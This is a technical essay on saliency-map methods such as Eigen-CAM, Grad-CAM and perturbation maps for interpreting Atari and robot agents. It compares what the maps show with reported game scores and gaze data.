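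Of the four claims someone might make about a highlighted ball, Eigen-CAM can therefore support only the one about activation. Claims about influence and task knowledge depend on the head, and claims about encoding need a probe. With uncentred data, a bright area shows that the layer is active there, but a dark area doesn't show that it is inactive, because there may be strong activity in another component. With centred data, one also has to check the sign.

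### Could strong features be the useful ones?

Muhammad and Yeasin consider it an advantage that Eigen-CAM does not depend on the head. They assume that training preserves the features relevant to the task and smooths out the others. If so, the strongest pattern in the last convolutional layer should usually be one that the network's output depends on, and the map would be indirect evidence of that influence.

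This assumption is partly reasonable, because the filters in an agent's backbone change during training only in response to errors passed back through the head (unless the agent has another training objective), so the two parts develop together. But training corrects the output, and a strong feature that the head already ignores causes no error there. For example, a filter for bright edges may respond to the scoreboard and the walls as well as the ball, and the head can give the unwanted cells small weights without the filter changing. The assumption is therefore a claim about how training usually turns out, and it needs to be tested on the kind of network in question.

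They also argue that a network can have good features and still misclassify an image because its fully connected layers separate the classes badly. Methods that start from the output would then give distorted maps. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 0.543 and "collie" 0.133, and Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. In another, the three most likely classes were "stole", "kimono" and "Windsor tie", and Eigen-CAM highlighted the tie, which had a probability of 0.055.

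A network can have good features and still give a wrong answer, and this applies to agents too. A Pong agent may have clear ball features and a head that uses them badly, for instance early in training. A map that doesn't depend on the head is then more useful for checking whether the backbone responds to the ball. But the highlighted tie shows only that this region activates the layer, which may not represent it as a tie. And a Grad-CAM map of a wrong answer isn't distorted if it shows what led to that answer. If an agent misses the ball because it relies on the score display, a map that highlights the score display reveals the fault, while one that highlights the ball would hide it. Grad-CAM can also explain the score for "collie", even though the network's top answer was "dogsled".

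Muhammad and Yeasin's experiment with adversarial images shows the same issue more clearly. They used DeepFool, a method that makes tiny changes to a picture until a classifier changes its answer. For two such pictures, the Grad-CAM maps changed along with VGG-16's answer, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and on the object. Muhammad and Yeasin present this as robustness and infer that adversarial changes mainly affect the fully connected layers.

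But the weights of those layers were the same before and after, so the same features would have produced the same output. The features must therefore have changed, either too slightly to see in the map or in components that Eigen-CAM leaves out. In the four-cell example, suppose the agent moves up when the ball's activation is above 3 and down when it is below. A drop from 3.1 to 2.9 reverses the action but leaves the uncentred map at (4, 4, 4, 0), so the map can't be showing what the decision depended on.

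### The localisation tests

Most of the original evidence for Eigen-CAM comes from a test of how well its highlights fit objects in photographs. Muhammad and Yeasin used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they kept the area where the map exceeded 5 to 15% of its maximum, depending on the network, and drew a box around the largest connected part. The box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with one drawn by a person. The table gives the error rate for Eigen-CAM and for the best of the five other methods on each network. One of these methods, CNN Fixations, traces strong activations from the class score back to the pixels.

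| Network | Eigen-CAM error | Best other method | Eigen-CAM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.02 | 65.17 (input gradients) | 12.15 |
| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 55.22 (CNN Fixations) | 7.55 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 57.53 (CNN Fixations) | 11.25 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 55.37 (CAM) | 0.30 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 48.34 (CAM) | −6.92 |

Muhammad and Yeasin report a 2.7% improvement on DenseNet in their text, but the errors in their table differ by only 0.3 points. They don't mention ResNet-101 in the text, though both CAM and CNN Fixations did better than Eigen-CAM on that network.

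The methods were also scored differently. Muhammad and Yeasin took most of the other methods' numbers from an earlier paper, and say that those methods were scored only on correct predictions, while Eigen-CAM was scored on every image. The effect on the result depends on how the earlier scores treated misclassified images. If the scores left these images out, the other methods had an easier test. If the scores counted them as errors, as the standard ImageNet localisation measure does, the other methods were penalised for the classifier's mistakes and Eigen-CAM wasn't. In that case, with a classifier that is wrong on 30% of images, none of the other methods could get its error below 30%, however good its boxes were.

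A later test, in *KPCA-CAM* by Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024), ranked the methods very differently. It used 5,000 ImageNet images, set the threshold at 15% for every method and required an overlap of at least 50%. For images that the network classified correctly, Eigen-CAM came last of six methods on all three networks. On VGG-16, its boxes were right 28.32% of the time, compared with 47.94% for Grad-CAM. Muhammad and Yeasin's error of 47.67% on the same network is an accuracy of 52.33%. Karmani and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they plausibly explain the low score by saying that Eigen-CAM finds the object but highlights too little of it, so the box is too small. A lower threshold would enlarge the box, so the score depends heavily on a setting that has nothing to do with the network.

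The same paper contains better evidence for Eigen-CAM. Karmani and colleagues blurred the 25% of each image that a map marked as most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On VGG-16, it fell by 54.84 points with Eigen-CAM and 55.37 with Grad-CAM. On DenseNet-161, it fell by 33.67 points with Eigen-CAM and 37.10 with Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM came close to Grad-CAM without using the classifier's output, which supports the assumption that a classifier's strongest features are often useful ones.

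However, they don't report the effect of blurring a random quarter of the image, or just its centre. Many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the middle, so almost any method that finds the object will find what the classifier uses. With a Pong agent, the question is which of several objects it relies on.

### When a picture contains several objects

Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) ran into this difficulty in *CAManim* with a photograph of a cat and a dog. When they used Eigen-CAM to explain "cat", it highlighted the dog. They scored the map by blurring the areas it marked as most important and, separately, those it marked as least important. A good map should have a positive score, because blurring the most important areas should hurt the network's prediction more. Eigen-CAM's score for "cat" was negative. On one network, its last-layer map of the same photograph scored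 0.124 as an explanation of "dog".

Eigen-CAM worked as designed here. Each picture has only one first component, and in this picture it highlights the dog. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that the method works well with a single subject, but that with several, someone has to decide which component belongs to which class. They call this hand-engineering and data leakage, because the user has to know where the cat is to choose the component that shows it. The choice would be harder with a game-playing agent, because no object in a Pong frame corresponds to "move up" as the cat in the picture corresponds to the class "cat".

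In *GFR-CAM*, a 2025 workshop paper, Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues call the reliance on one component "explanatory tunnel vision". Their method produces a series of maps, the first of which is analogous to Eigen-CAM's. For each later map, it removes what the previous components explain and looks for the strongest pattern in the remainder. They report that these later maps separate objects, or parts of objects, more cleanly than Eigen-CAM's later components do.

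The source of this improvement is unclear. They tried several families of functions for the removal step and chose linear ones. With linear functions, the procedure as written is the same as ordinary PCA, because subtracting the first component and finding the strongest pattern in the rest gives the second component of the SVD. Any difference from Eigen-CAM must then come from another part of the implementation, such as centring or the treatment of negative values.

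Their measurements also suggest caution about later components in general. For a Swin Transformer image classifier, they kept only the region a map highlighted and recorded how much confidence the network lost. The average loss was 91% for Eigen-CAM and 80% for GFR-CAM with second-component maps, and 94% and 87% with third-component maps. These regions may well show real objects, but they contain little of what the classifier needed for its answer.

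### Changing the decomposition or adding the output

Karmani and colleagues' own method, KPCA-CAM, replaces the SVD of the activations with a decomposition of similarities between positions. If xᵢ is the list of activations at position i, their sigmoid version computes

K(i, j) = tanh(γ xᵢ·xⱼ + r)

for every pair of positions, with γ = 0.1, and takes the first eigenvector of this table of similarities as the basis for the map. This allows for curved patterns that a weighted sum of channels can't capture. It also gave the best boxes in their localisation test, with 72.46% correct on VGG-16.

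In the four-cell example with r = 0, KPCA-CAM still highlights the background. The three background cells are similar to each other and have a combined strength of 2.77, while the ball has 0.72. Eigen-CAM would switch to the ball at an activation of about 7, but KPCA-CAM would not switch at any activation, because tanh never exceeds 1 and a single cell therefore can't outweigh three similar ones. This bias toward area may help explain why the method's boxes fit large objects better, but it would be a drawback for finding Pong's tiny ball. The head is also absent from KPCA-CAM's formula, so like Eigen-CAM, it can't show influence.

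Two other variants do use the network's output. EigenGradCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient, as HiResCAM does, and then takes the first component of the products instead of summing the channels. Chung and Ying's Seg-Eigen-CAM uses the gradients' absolute values and adds the sign rule. Both can be action-specific. If the head doesn't use the background channel in the first example, that channel's gradients are zero, and only the ball channel remains in the table.

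However, taking a component instead of a sum can highlight a cell that has no net effect on the score. Suppose two channels respond to the ball, and one adds 2 to the score for "up" while the other subtracts 2. HiResCAM adds these contributions and correctly gives the ball's cell a value of 0. EigenGradCAM treats the pair (2, −2) as a strong pattern and, without centring, gives the cell a value of about 2.8.

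EigenGradCAM also can't separate evidence for an action from evidence against it. Computing the map for −y instead of y reverses the sign of every number in the table. The SVD then gives the same map, except perhaps for its sign, which was already arbitrary. So a feature that makes the agent move up and one that stops it from moving up can produce the same picture. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* offers a smoothing option that applies the same SVD step to other methods to remove noise from their maps. A heatmap labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore show the first component of the weighted feature maps rather than their sum, and readers need to know which it shows before they take a bright area as support for the action.

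## Eigen-CAM pictures of Atari encoders set against their game scores

If Eigen-CAM maps show what a backbone has learned about a game, they should have some relation to how well an agent can play with that backbone. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports both maps and scores for a set of Atari encoders, which are backbones trained once and then reused for other tasks. The paper concludes from the maps that encoders trained only on single images struggle to capture the objects that matter in a game, while encoders trained on richer data capture them. The scores are consistent with this conclusion in some games and contradict it in others.

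### How the encoders were trained and tested

The benchmark, Atari-PB, uses a ResNet-50 backbone, which is much deeper than the classic Atari network. It turns four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells. The training data are 10 million steps of play from 50 games, recorded while DQN agents were learning. The score tables cover encoders trained with one of eleven objectives, which Kim and colleagues group by the data each objective uses.

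| Data | Encoders | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | CURL, MAE | Match two altered copies of a frame (CURL); fill in hidden parts of a frame (MAE) |
| Video | ATC, R3M, SiamMAE | Match a frame with one a few steps later (ATC, R3M); fill in hidden parts of a later frame (SiamMAE) |
| Demonstrations (frames and actions) | BC, SPR, IDM | Predict the player's action (BC); predict the features of future frames (SPR); work out which action led from one frame to the next (IDM) |
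| Trajectories (frames, actions and rewards) | CQL-M, CQL-D, DT | Estimate the value of each action (CQL-M, CQL-D); predict the action that goes with a desired total reward (DT) |

After this pre-training, they froze the backbone and trained a new head for each game. The head multiplies every cell of every feature map by its own learned weight, averages each map into one number, and passes these numbers through fully connected layers.

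They trained these heads in two ways. In behaviour cloning, the head learned to copy the actions in 50,000 frames of expert play. In online reinforcement learning, the agent played for 50,000 steps and learned from its own rewards. As a baseline, they trained heads on a frozen backbone with random weights.

The test games were the 50 from pre-training, ten new games with similar tasks, and five with very different tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems.

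### What Kim and colleagues saw in the maps

Kim and colleagues drew the maps to support conclusions they had already reached from the scores. For their appendix, they randomly sampled one frame from each of four games. Space Invaders and Boxing were among the pre-training games, while Assault and Pong were new but similar. They report that in all four games the image-only encoders had difficulty with the important objects, while the other encoders identified them.

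In their main text, Kim and colleagues make the narrower claim that in Space Invaders and Assault, the BC and CQL-D maps concentrated on the player's figure, while the ATC map did not. They take this as support for the idea that training on actions and rewards gives an encoder knowledge of the task that can transfer to a game that looks different.

This is a claim about task knowledge, but Eigen-CAM measures only which pattern is strongest in a layer. The maps could still be useful indirect evidence of task knowledge if agents using encoders with better maps also played better.

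### The scores for the same four games

The table gives the average score after behaviour cloning, followed by the average score after online training. Random play and DQN have one score each because they don't use these encoders.

| Encoder | Space Invaders | Boxing | Assault | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 148.0 | 0.1 | 222.4 | −20.7 |
| DQN | 1,794.2 | 78.0 | 1,525.2 | 16.6 |
| Random weights | 190.8 / 326.5 | 9.5 / −0.3 | 414.6 / 607.7 | −20.7 / −20.2 |
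| MAE | 190.6 / 331.3 | 14.9 / 7.6 | 134.0 / 572.8 | −19.9 / −20.4 |
| CURL | 198.4 / 252.4 | 54.7 / 2.0 | 396.8 / 439.8 | −20.6 / −18.3 |
| ATC | 179.4 / 275.3 | 59.4 / −2.4 | 623.0 / 453.9 | −6.9 / −11.8 |
| SiamMAE | 296.2 / 264.6 | 60.1 / −1.4 | 726.7 / 564.7 | −16.3 / −17.6 |
| R3M | 215.6 / 257.7 | 52.3 / 1.9 | 618.4 / 379.3 | −3.2 / −11.7 |
| BC | 266.0 / 288.5 | 32.3 / 3.0 | 758.5 / 371.4 | −0.9 / 2.8 |
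| SPR | 169.5 / 304.1 | 82.5 / 6.4 | 550.0 / 510.3 | −2.3 / 0.6 |
| IDM | 250.2 / 210.0 | 49.5 / 2.8 | 751.1 / 334.9 | 3.0 / −9.0 |
| DT | 209.8 / 415.2 | 67.0 / 1.1 | 795.0 / 351.3 | 4.2 / −1.0 |
| CQL-M | 168.4 / 274.5 | 72.2 / 8.1 | 738.2 / 545.9 | −2.2 / −12.0 |
| CQL-D | 263.8 / 367.2 | 45.3 / 1.6 | 702.7 / 461.1 | −4.7 / −5.4 |

After behaviour cloning, the scores in Assault and Pong fully agreed with the interpretation of the maps. In both games, all nine encoders trained on richer data beat MAE and CURL. MAE scored worse than random play in Assault.

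The Assault result also holds with different training data. Kim and colleagues pre-trained CURL, ATC, BC and CQL-D again on four other datasets, which were smaller, larger, or taken from weaker or stronger play, and CURL came last in Assault every time.

CURL's score of −20.6 in Pong looks like an exception. On the other four datasets, it scored between −9.8 and −2.7, and with data from stronger play it beat ATC, which scored −5.1. So the Pong map may correctly show a weakness of one encoder, but that weakness doesn't seem typical of training on images.

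The Boxing scores are harder to reconcile with the maps. CURL scored 54.7 and beat four of the nine encoders, including BC and CQL-D, the two that the main text describes as focusing on the player in other games. According to the caption to the Boxing and Space Invaders maps, demonstration data gives encoders an "improved ability in capturing and understanding important features", but two of the three demonstration encoders did worse than CURL in Boxing.

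CURL's score is also about 70% of the way from random play to DQN. It's hard to see how a head could do this unless the frozen features encoded where the two boxers were. More likely, this information was in the layer but outside its strongest component. CURL's objective may encourage this, because it trains the network to tell a frame apart from others in the same batch. If the batch covers many games, the background alone is often enough to do that.

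In Space Invaders, ATC, SPR and CQL-M scored below both image-only encoders and below the encoder with random weights. The differences are only about 10 to 30 points. The scores average three runs, and the tables don't give the spread for individual games, so the exact order may be partly chance.

However, none of the encoders did well in Space Invaders. The best, SiamMAE, scored 9% of the way from random play to DQN, and BC scored 7%. An Eigen-CAM map can therefore highlight the player's ship even when the agent using that encoder has learned very little about playing.

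### One map with two different scores

Because the backbone is frozen, Eigen-CAM gives the same map for a given frame after either behaviour cloning or online training. If the maps showed how useful an encoder was for a game, the encoders should rank similarly under both kinds of training. The rankings are roughly similar in Pong, where all nine again beat both image-only encoders, but their advantage mostly disappears in the other three games.

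| Number of the nine that beat both MAE and CURL | Behaviour cloning | Online training |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 6 | 2 |
| Boxing | 5 | 1 |
| Assault | 9 | 0 |
| Pong | 9 | 9 |

In Assault, MAE had the lowest score of all after behaviour cloning. After online training, it had the highest score of the eleven pre-trained encoders, but the encoder with random weights scored higher still. In Space Invaders, random weights beat seven of the nine encoders whose training used more than single images.

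The online scores are limited evidence, partly because an agent has to explore during online training and 50,000 steps gives it little time. No encoder scored above 8.1 in Boxing, for example, so the ranking in that game is not very informative. The four games also seem unusual. Across the pre-training games, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between performance after behaviour cloning and after online training. The correlation was 0.61 for the similar new games and 0.63 for the very different ones.

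But they chose to show the maps for these games. On Assault, the richer encoders did better after behaviour cloning but worse than MAE online, and the same maps can't be evidence for both results. How useful the features are depends on what the head has to learn from them and how it is trained, and neither affects the map.

### Different transfer behind similar maps

The average scores after behaviour cloning support Kim and colleagues' general conclusion better than the scores on individual games do. For a selection of encoders, the table shows interquartile means, which are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. A value of 0 corresponds to random play. In the first two columns, 1 corresponds to DQN, and in the last column it corresponds to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, after 2 million steps. Values in the last column can therefore be compared with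 each other but not with those in the first two.

| Encoder | Pre-training games | Similar new games | Very different games |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.264 |
| CURL | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.355 |
| ATC | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.537 |
| BC | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.440 |
| CQL-M | 0.330 | 0.203 | 0.390 |

All nine of the richer encoders beat MAE and CURL in each of the three groups of games, so the maps and these averages divide the encoders in the same way. But the nine differ greatly from one another: CQL-M ranked first of the eleven on the pre-training games and ninth on the very different ones, while ATC's ranks were the reverse. The appendix nevertheless describes the maps of the video and trajectory groups in much the same terms, as identifying the relevant objects. Someone choosing an encoder for a new game would learn more from these scores than from that description.

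The main text does use the maps to explain such differences. It contrasts Assault with Surround, one of the very different games, in which players must avoid each other's trails. According to Kim and colleagues, task-specific knowledge helps in Assault but not in Surround.

The Surround scores don't show this clearly. After behaviour cloning, ATC, BC and CQL-D scored almost the same (−9.05, −9.11 and −9.02), while random play scored −9.98 and Rainbow −7.81. IDM, which also learned from actions, scored best of the encoders, at −8.76. The averages support the general idea that what an encoder learns from rewards transfers less well to unfamiliar tasks, but they cover only five games.

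### Limits of the maps themselves

Kim and colleagues judged the maps by eye, with one frame per game, so a highlight might be in the right place only in that frame. They could have taken object positions from the console's memory and, over thousands of frames, compared the share of each map's brightness that fell on the player's ship with the share of the frame that the ship covered.

The grid is also too coarse for some of the claims. It has 6 cells across 84 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a 14-by-14 square of 196 pixels. Kim and colleagues note that some Atari objects are only one or two pixels, and they list Pong among the games with small objects. A two-pixel ball covers about 1% of a cell. ResNet-50 also has so many layers that each cell's receptive field is wider than the whole frame.

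These pictures don't show a policy either, because Kim and colleagues could have made them before training any of the heads that produced the scores.

Kim and colleagues applied Eigen-CAM to what they call their "main models", but their discussion and captions also lack an important comparison, a map of the backbone with random weights. They had such a backbone, and in several comparisons agents played better with it than with the pre-trained ones. If its map also highlighted the player's ship, then a highlighted ship in a pre-trained encoder's map would not be evidence that pre-training had taught the encoder anything about the ship.

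### Later uses in games and robotics

*RankNEAT* (2022) also used Eigen-CAM outside reinforcement learning, on a model trained to predict how aroused a player was from video of the game. It describes the bright areas, which include the player's avatar, the score and the enemies, as "important predictors of arousal". But Eigen-CAM can't show which areas the prediction depended on, just as it can't show which areas an agent's actions depended on.

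*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example with simulated bodies that learn to move. Its networks learn from video without recorded actions. An inverse model compresses the change between two frames into a list of numbers, called a latent action, and a forward model uses this list to predict the next frame. Later, a policy learns to produce latent actions, and a small decoder turns them into real ones.

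A moving background is a problem because the forward model has to predict it too, so the latent action ends up encoding information about the background. MaskLAM, a method from Fechner and colleagues, counts prediction errors only on the pixels of the body.

One comparison used Eigen-CAM maps of the inverse model for ten consecutive frames of a running cheetah. The highlights drifted across the background with LAPO, the standard method, but stayed on the cheetah and the ground under its feet with MaskLAM.

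The scores are consistent with the pictures. On the four tasks of this type with moving backgrounds, the error of a linear probe trained to read the true action from the latent action fell from 0.511 to 0.206, and the agents' average return rose from 7.6% to 37.8% of the expert's. Fechner and colleagues wanted to know whether the background dominated what the network had learned, and Eigen-CAM is also better suited to that question than to many others.

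However, the highlight on the cheetah could have a simpler explanation. MaskLAM's inverse model receives the cheetah's outline as an extra input, and LAPO's doesn't. A filter that merely copied the outline would light up the cheetah in every frame. Fechner and colleagues also trained a version without the extra input. A map of that version would help settle the matter, but they show maps only for LAPO and the full MaskLAM.

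They take the highlight on the ground as a sign that the model has learned to attend to the surface the cheetah pushes against. The captions go further and say that warmer colours mean more influence on the latent action, but Eigen-CAM doesn't measure that influence.

Fechner and colleagues' own experiments give little support for this. They trained another version with everything but the cheetah blacked out, and its probe error was statistically indistinguishable from MaskLAM's. They suggest that the ground adds little information in these tasks but that surroundings would matter in real video, for instance of someone riding a scooter. MaskLAM's network may still use the ground, since the blacked-out version is a different network. But enlarging a coarse grid could also make a highlight spill past the feet.

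In related work on robots, *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps with measured scores for a range of encoders. It highlights the worst encoder, whose maps had no clear focus, and the best, whose maps focused sharply on the robot's gripper and the objects. The match between maps and scores for these two is encouraging, but Atari-PB shows why the encoders in between matter. Comparing only CURL and BC there would have suggested a similarly good match in Assault and a bad one in Boxing.

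Encoders can also look different because their maps were made differently. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares three encoders using a different kind of map for each. One method applies PCA to each image separately, much like Eigen-CAM with centred data, while the paper's own encoder is shown with an attention map. The software clips values below the attention map's median before displaying it, so about half the map is uniformly dark however widely the encoder's attention is spread.

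*FOCUS* (2026) makes a more cautious claim. It averages the strength of a robot encoder's feature maps over all channels and explicitly presents the result only as a simple check, not as a formal explanation of the policy's behaviour.

*DynaFLIP* (2026) connects its maps to a trained policy. It uses Grad-CAM and explains the negative squared difference between the action the policy predicts and the correct one, so the head does affect the map. For a robot with a single action number, the quantity is

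y = −(â − a)²

where â is the predicted action and a the correct one. Its derivative with respect to an activation A is −2(â − a) · ∂â/∂A. If the prediction is 0.1 too high, the derivative is −0.2 · ∂â/∂A, and if it is 0.1 too low, the derivative is +0.2 · ∂â/∂A. The two maps have opposite signs, so after Grad-CAM removes negative values, they highlight different regions. If the prediction is exactly right, the map is blank. These maps therefore show which features would reduce the policy's current error if they were stronger. Explaining â itself would show which features raise the predicted action, whether or not it is correct.

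## What maps of trained agents appear to show, and what people conclude from them

Once an agent has a trained head, researchers can compute maps from its action scores or value estimate, neither of which Eigen-CAM uses. These maps can be evidence of what influences those outputs, but people usually draw larger conclusions from them. According to Beylier and colleagues, researchers typically draw maps of a few frames for one trained agent and interpret its strategy by looking at them. Atrey and colleagues found that the resulting explanations were often unfalsifiable.

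In a typical example, *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (Sobh and Darwish, 2018) trained an agent on a simple scenario in the shooting game Doom, in which it moves sideways and shoots a monster on the opposite wall. The agent received a blurry view of the whole frame and a sharp view of its centre. Input-gradient maps were bright around the monster in both views, and Sobh and Darwish took this as a sign of "reasonable learning". But the monster appears in a different place each time, so the agent's score had already shown that it was somehow using the monster's position to kill it quickly.

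Blacking out the centre view alone left the agent with 60.6% of its trained advantage over an untrained agent, while blacking out the whole-frame view alone left it with only 41.7%. The agent therefore seems to have relied more on the whole-frame view, even though the map of the centre view focused more sharply on the monster.

### What blurring suggested about strong agents

The best-known maps of Atari agents are the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues. Their altered frame is

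I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a grid of weights between 0 and 1 that selects the region. It is largest at the chosen point and falls off like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If M is 1 at the centre, it is about 0.6 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.14 at 10 pixels.

The blur in A has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. It would reduce a one-pixel ball of brightness 1 on a black background to about 0.02, nearly deleting it. Blurring changes nothing in the middle of a large, evenly coloured area, so the map is dark there however much the agent depends on that area. If the ball is 5 pixels from a paddle, blurring the ball also blurs much of the paddle. These maps measure influence, but they are biased towards small objects and edges and can't fully separate neighbouring objects.

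Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on 40 million frames each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and all three agents played better than the human baselines. The researchers drew one map for the policy and another for the value estimate.

The Pong agent beat its opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Greydanus and colleagues watched it play and thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the maps, which highlighted little except the agent's own paddle while it prepared its shot, and highlighted the ball afterward. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

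The maps show that blurring the agent's paddle influenced the scores more than blurring the ball in the current frame. The conclusion that the agent memorised a series of moves is a claim about task knowledge, and testing it would require a different opponent. Later experiments with altered opponents found that Pong agents depend on the opponent they trained with. But those agents seemed to rely on watching the opponent's paddle, which was mostly dark in these maps, so the two groups of agents may have become dependent in different ways.

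Greydanus and colleagues also tested the agent's memory layer by shrinking its stored values by 1% and measuring the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. This fits the idea that the layer held the ball's earlier course, but they caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" describes a Space Invaders agent that might have been firing into dense groups of aliens or choosing individual targets. Watching it play didn't settle which. The policy map, which shows what parts of the screen affect the agent's choice of action, highlighted one alien, and the agent then shot at it. The value map, which shows what affects its estimate of future reward, highlighted the same alien before the reward arrived. The paper calls this a sophisticated aiming strategy.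 The sequence is better evidence than a single bright spot, because the agent's behaviour matched the map. But an alien directly above the ship might both affect the action scores and be the most likely to get hit, even if the agent hadn't selected it in advance. Counting how often the next shot hit the highlighted alien rather than the nearest one would have helped show whether the agent was choosing targets.

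In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The saliency map for the agent's value estimate was fairly dark at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and kept doing so for 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". But this kind of agent chooses its actions from the policy's output, not the value estimate. The map shows that the left of the wall affected the agent's forecast of future reward, but that isn't evidence that the agent was aiming there.

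### Agents that are still learning, or fail to learn

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of their agents during training and drew maps for each copy. They used the same frames for every copy, taken from games played by the fully trained agents, so differences between the maps came from the networks, not the situations. In Breakout, the policy maps were unfocused at first and later highlighted the ball and paddle. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents' maps highlighted the shield above the ship, while later ones highlighted aliens. This is evidence that training changed which regions influenced the output, but it is weaker evidence about the half-trained agents' strategies, because those agents might rarely reach these frames in their own games.

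The maps were perhaps most useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors the agents had cleared of dots, but not the ghosts or the player's own character. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. An agent still loses the chance to earn more points when it dies, but this is a much less direct signal than a penalty.

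Here, the map suggested a hypothesis that the researchers could check without it, and they confirmed that there was no penalty. To confirm that the missing penalty was why the agents played badly, they could have added one, trained new agents, and seen whether those agents avoided ghosts.

### Agents trained to use a planted hint

The strongest evidence for these perturbation maps comes from agents whose training gave them a shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which the agents could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game.

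Greydanus and colleagues trained control agents in the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games, with those of the agents given useful hints highlighting the hint pixels.

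This supports the claim about influence better than the maps of ordinary agents do, because the researchers could be fairly sure of the answer in advance. They could have been more certain if they had changed the hint to a wrong action and checked whether the agent followed it.

It is also an easy case, because the hint was in a part of the frame that should have been irrelevant, so any highlight there was suspicious. It is harder to detect a Pong agent that predicts the ball from the opponent's paddle, because a good player might also watch the paddle and a highlight on it looks sensible. The test also doesn't validate maps made without using the network's output, such as Eigen-CAM's.

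### Grad-CAM in three Atari games

Weitkamp and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain the actions of agents in Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest. In Pong and BeamRider, they compared a fully trained agent with one that had trained for less time. One of the researchers played an episode of each of these two games and picked frames from it, so that the choice of frames wouldn't favour either agent.

In Pong, the partly trained agent's maps highlighted the ball in several frames in which the agent moved up to meet it. The fully trained agent scored in the same way in almost every round and then retreated to the lower right corner. Weitkamp and colleagues concluded that it was mostly waiting to repeat a strategy that worked, rather than reacting to the ball. The agent's perfect score of 21 in all 100 test games supports this at least as well as the maps do. The frames came from a human's game, so they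 may also have been unfamiliar to the agent.

In BeamRider, the player has three torpedoes, and some enemies can only be destroyed with them. The agents wasted theirs at the beginning. The maps of the fully trained agent strongly highlighted the icons of the remaining torpedoes, even when its chosen action wouldn't fire one. In 219 of 300 frames from a game in which the human player had saved the torpedoes, the agent chose an action that would fire one. This count is direct evidence that the agent fires torpedoes too readily. The highlighting suggests that the icons influenced the action scores, but they may not have affected which action the agent chose.

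In Seaquest, the agent died because it never learned to surface for oxygen. The oxygen bar was dark in the maps, and Weitkamp and colleagues suggested that the agent had never connected the bar with the end of the game. That is plausible, and the darkness is consistent with the bar having little influence. But the network could still have encoded the oxygen level without using it, and testing for that would require a probe.

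Weitkamp and colleagues also showed maps that were hard to interpret, and their explanations reveal a general problem.

| What the map highlighted | Their possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Much of the Pong field, but not the ball | There may still be some pattern |
| Areas next to the player and enemies in BeamRider | The agent may be calculating trajectories or safe places |
| Seemingly random areas in Seaquest | The agent may have too little evidence to prefer any action |

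Almost any map can support a story about good play if a highlight on an enemy is taken to mean that the agent is watching it, and a highlight beside the enemy that the agent is calculating where it will go. The highlights may also have simpler explanations, such as a coarse or badly stretched grid, or colours rescaled when the gradients are close to zero. Weitkamp and colleagues recognised that looking at examples wasn't enough, and proposed a user study or an automatic measure as future work.

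### Attention layers and human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues tried to evaluate maps more objectively by comparing maps from the network's attention layer with where people looked. The gaze recordings came from Atari-HEAD, a dataset with 44 hours of human play from 16 games.

One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A score of 0 is expected by chance, and a score of 1 means the map was, on average, one standard deviation brighter at those points than its overall mean.

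One study used normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) to compare five designs with human gaze in five games, and no single design matched gaze best overall. The study reports that all the designs did better than random, but one had a negative NSS, which is below chance, in Ms. Pac-Man (−0.136) and Space Invaders (−0.230).

Their results also show that a closer match to human gaze doesn't go with better play. Sparse FLS, which adds an attention layer to the classic Atari network, had the highest average game score of the five designs in every game, but it had the highest NSS only in Enduro, a racing game.

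| Game | Score, Sparse FLS | Score, best other design | NSS, Sparse FLS | NSS, best other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 624 | 605 | 0.510 | 1.385 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 3,851 | 1.588 | 0.922 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,421 | 4,977 | 0.631 | 0.943 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 1,670 | 0.556 | 0.955 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 2,562 | 1.664 | 1.899 |

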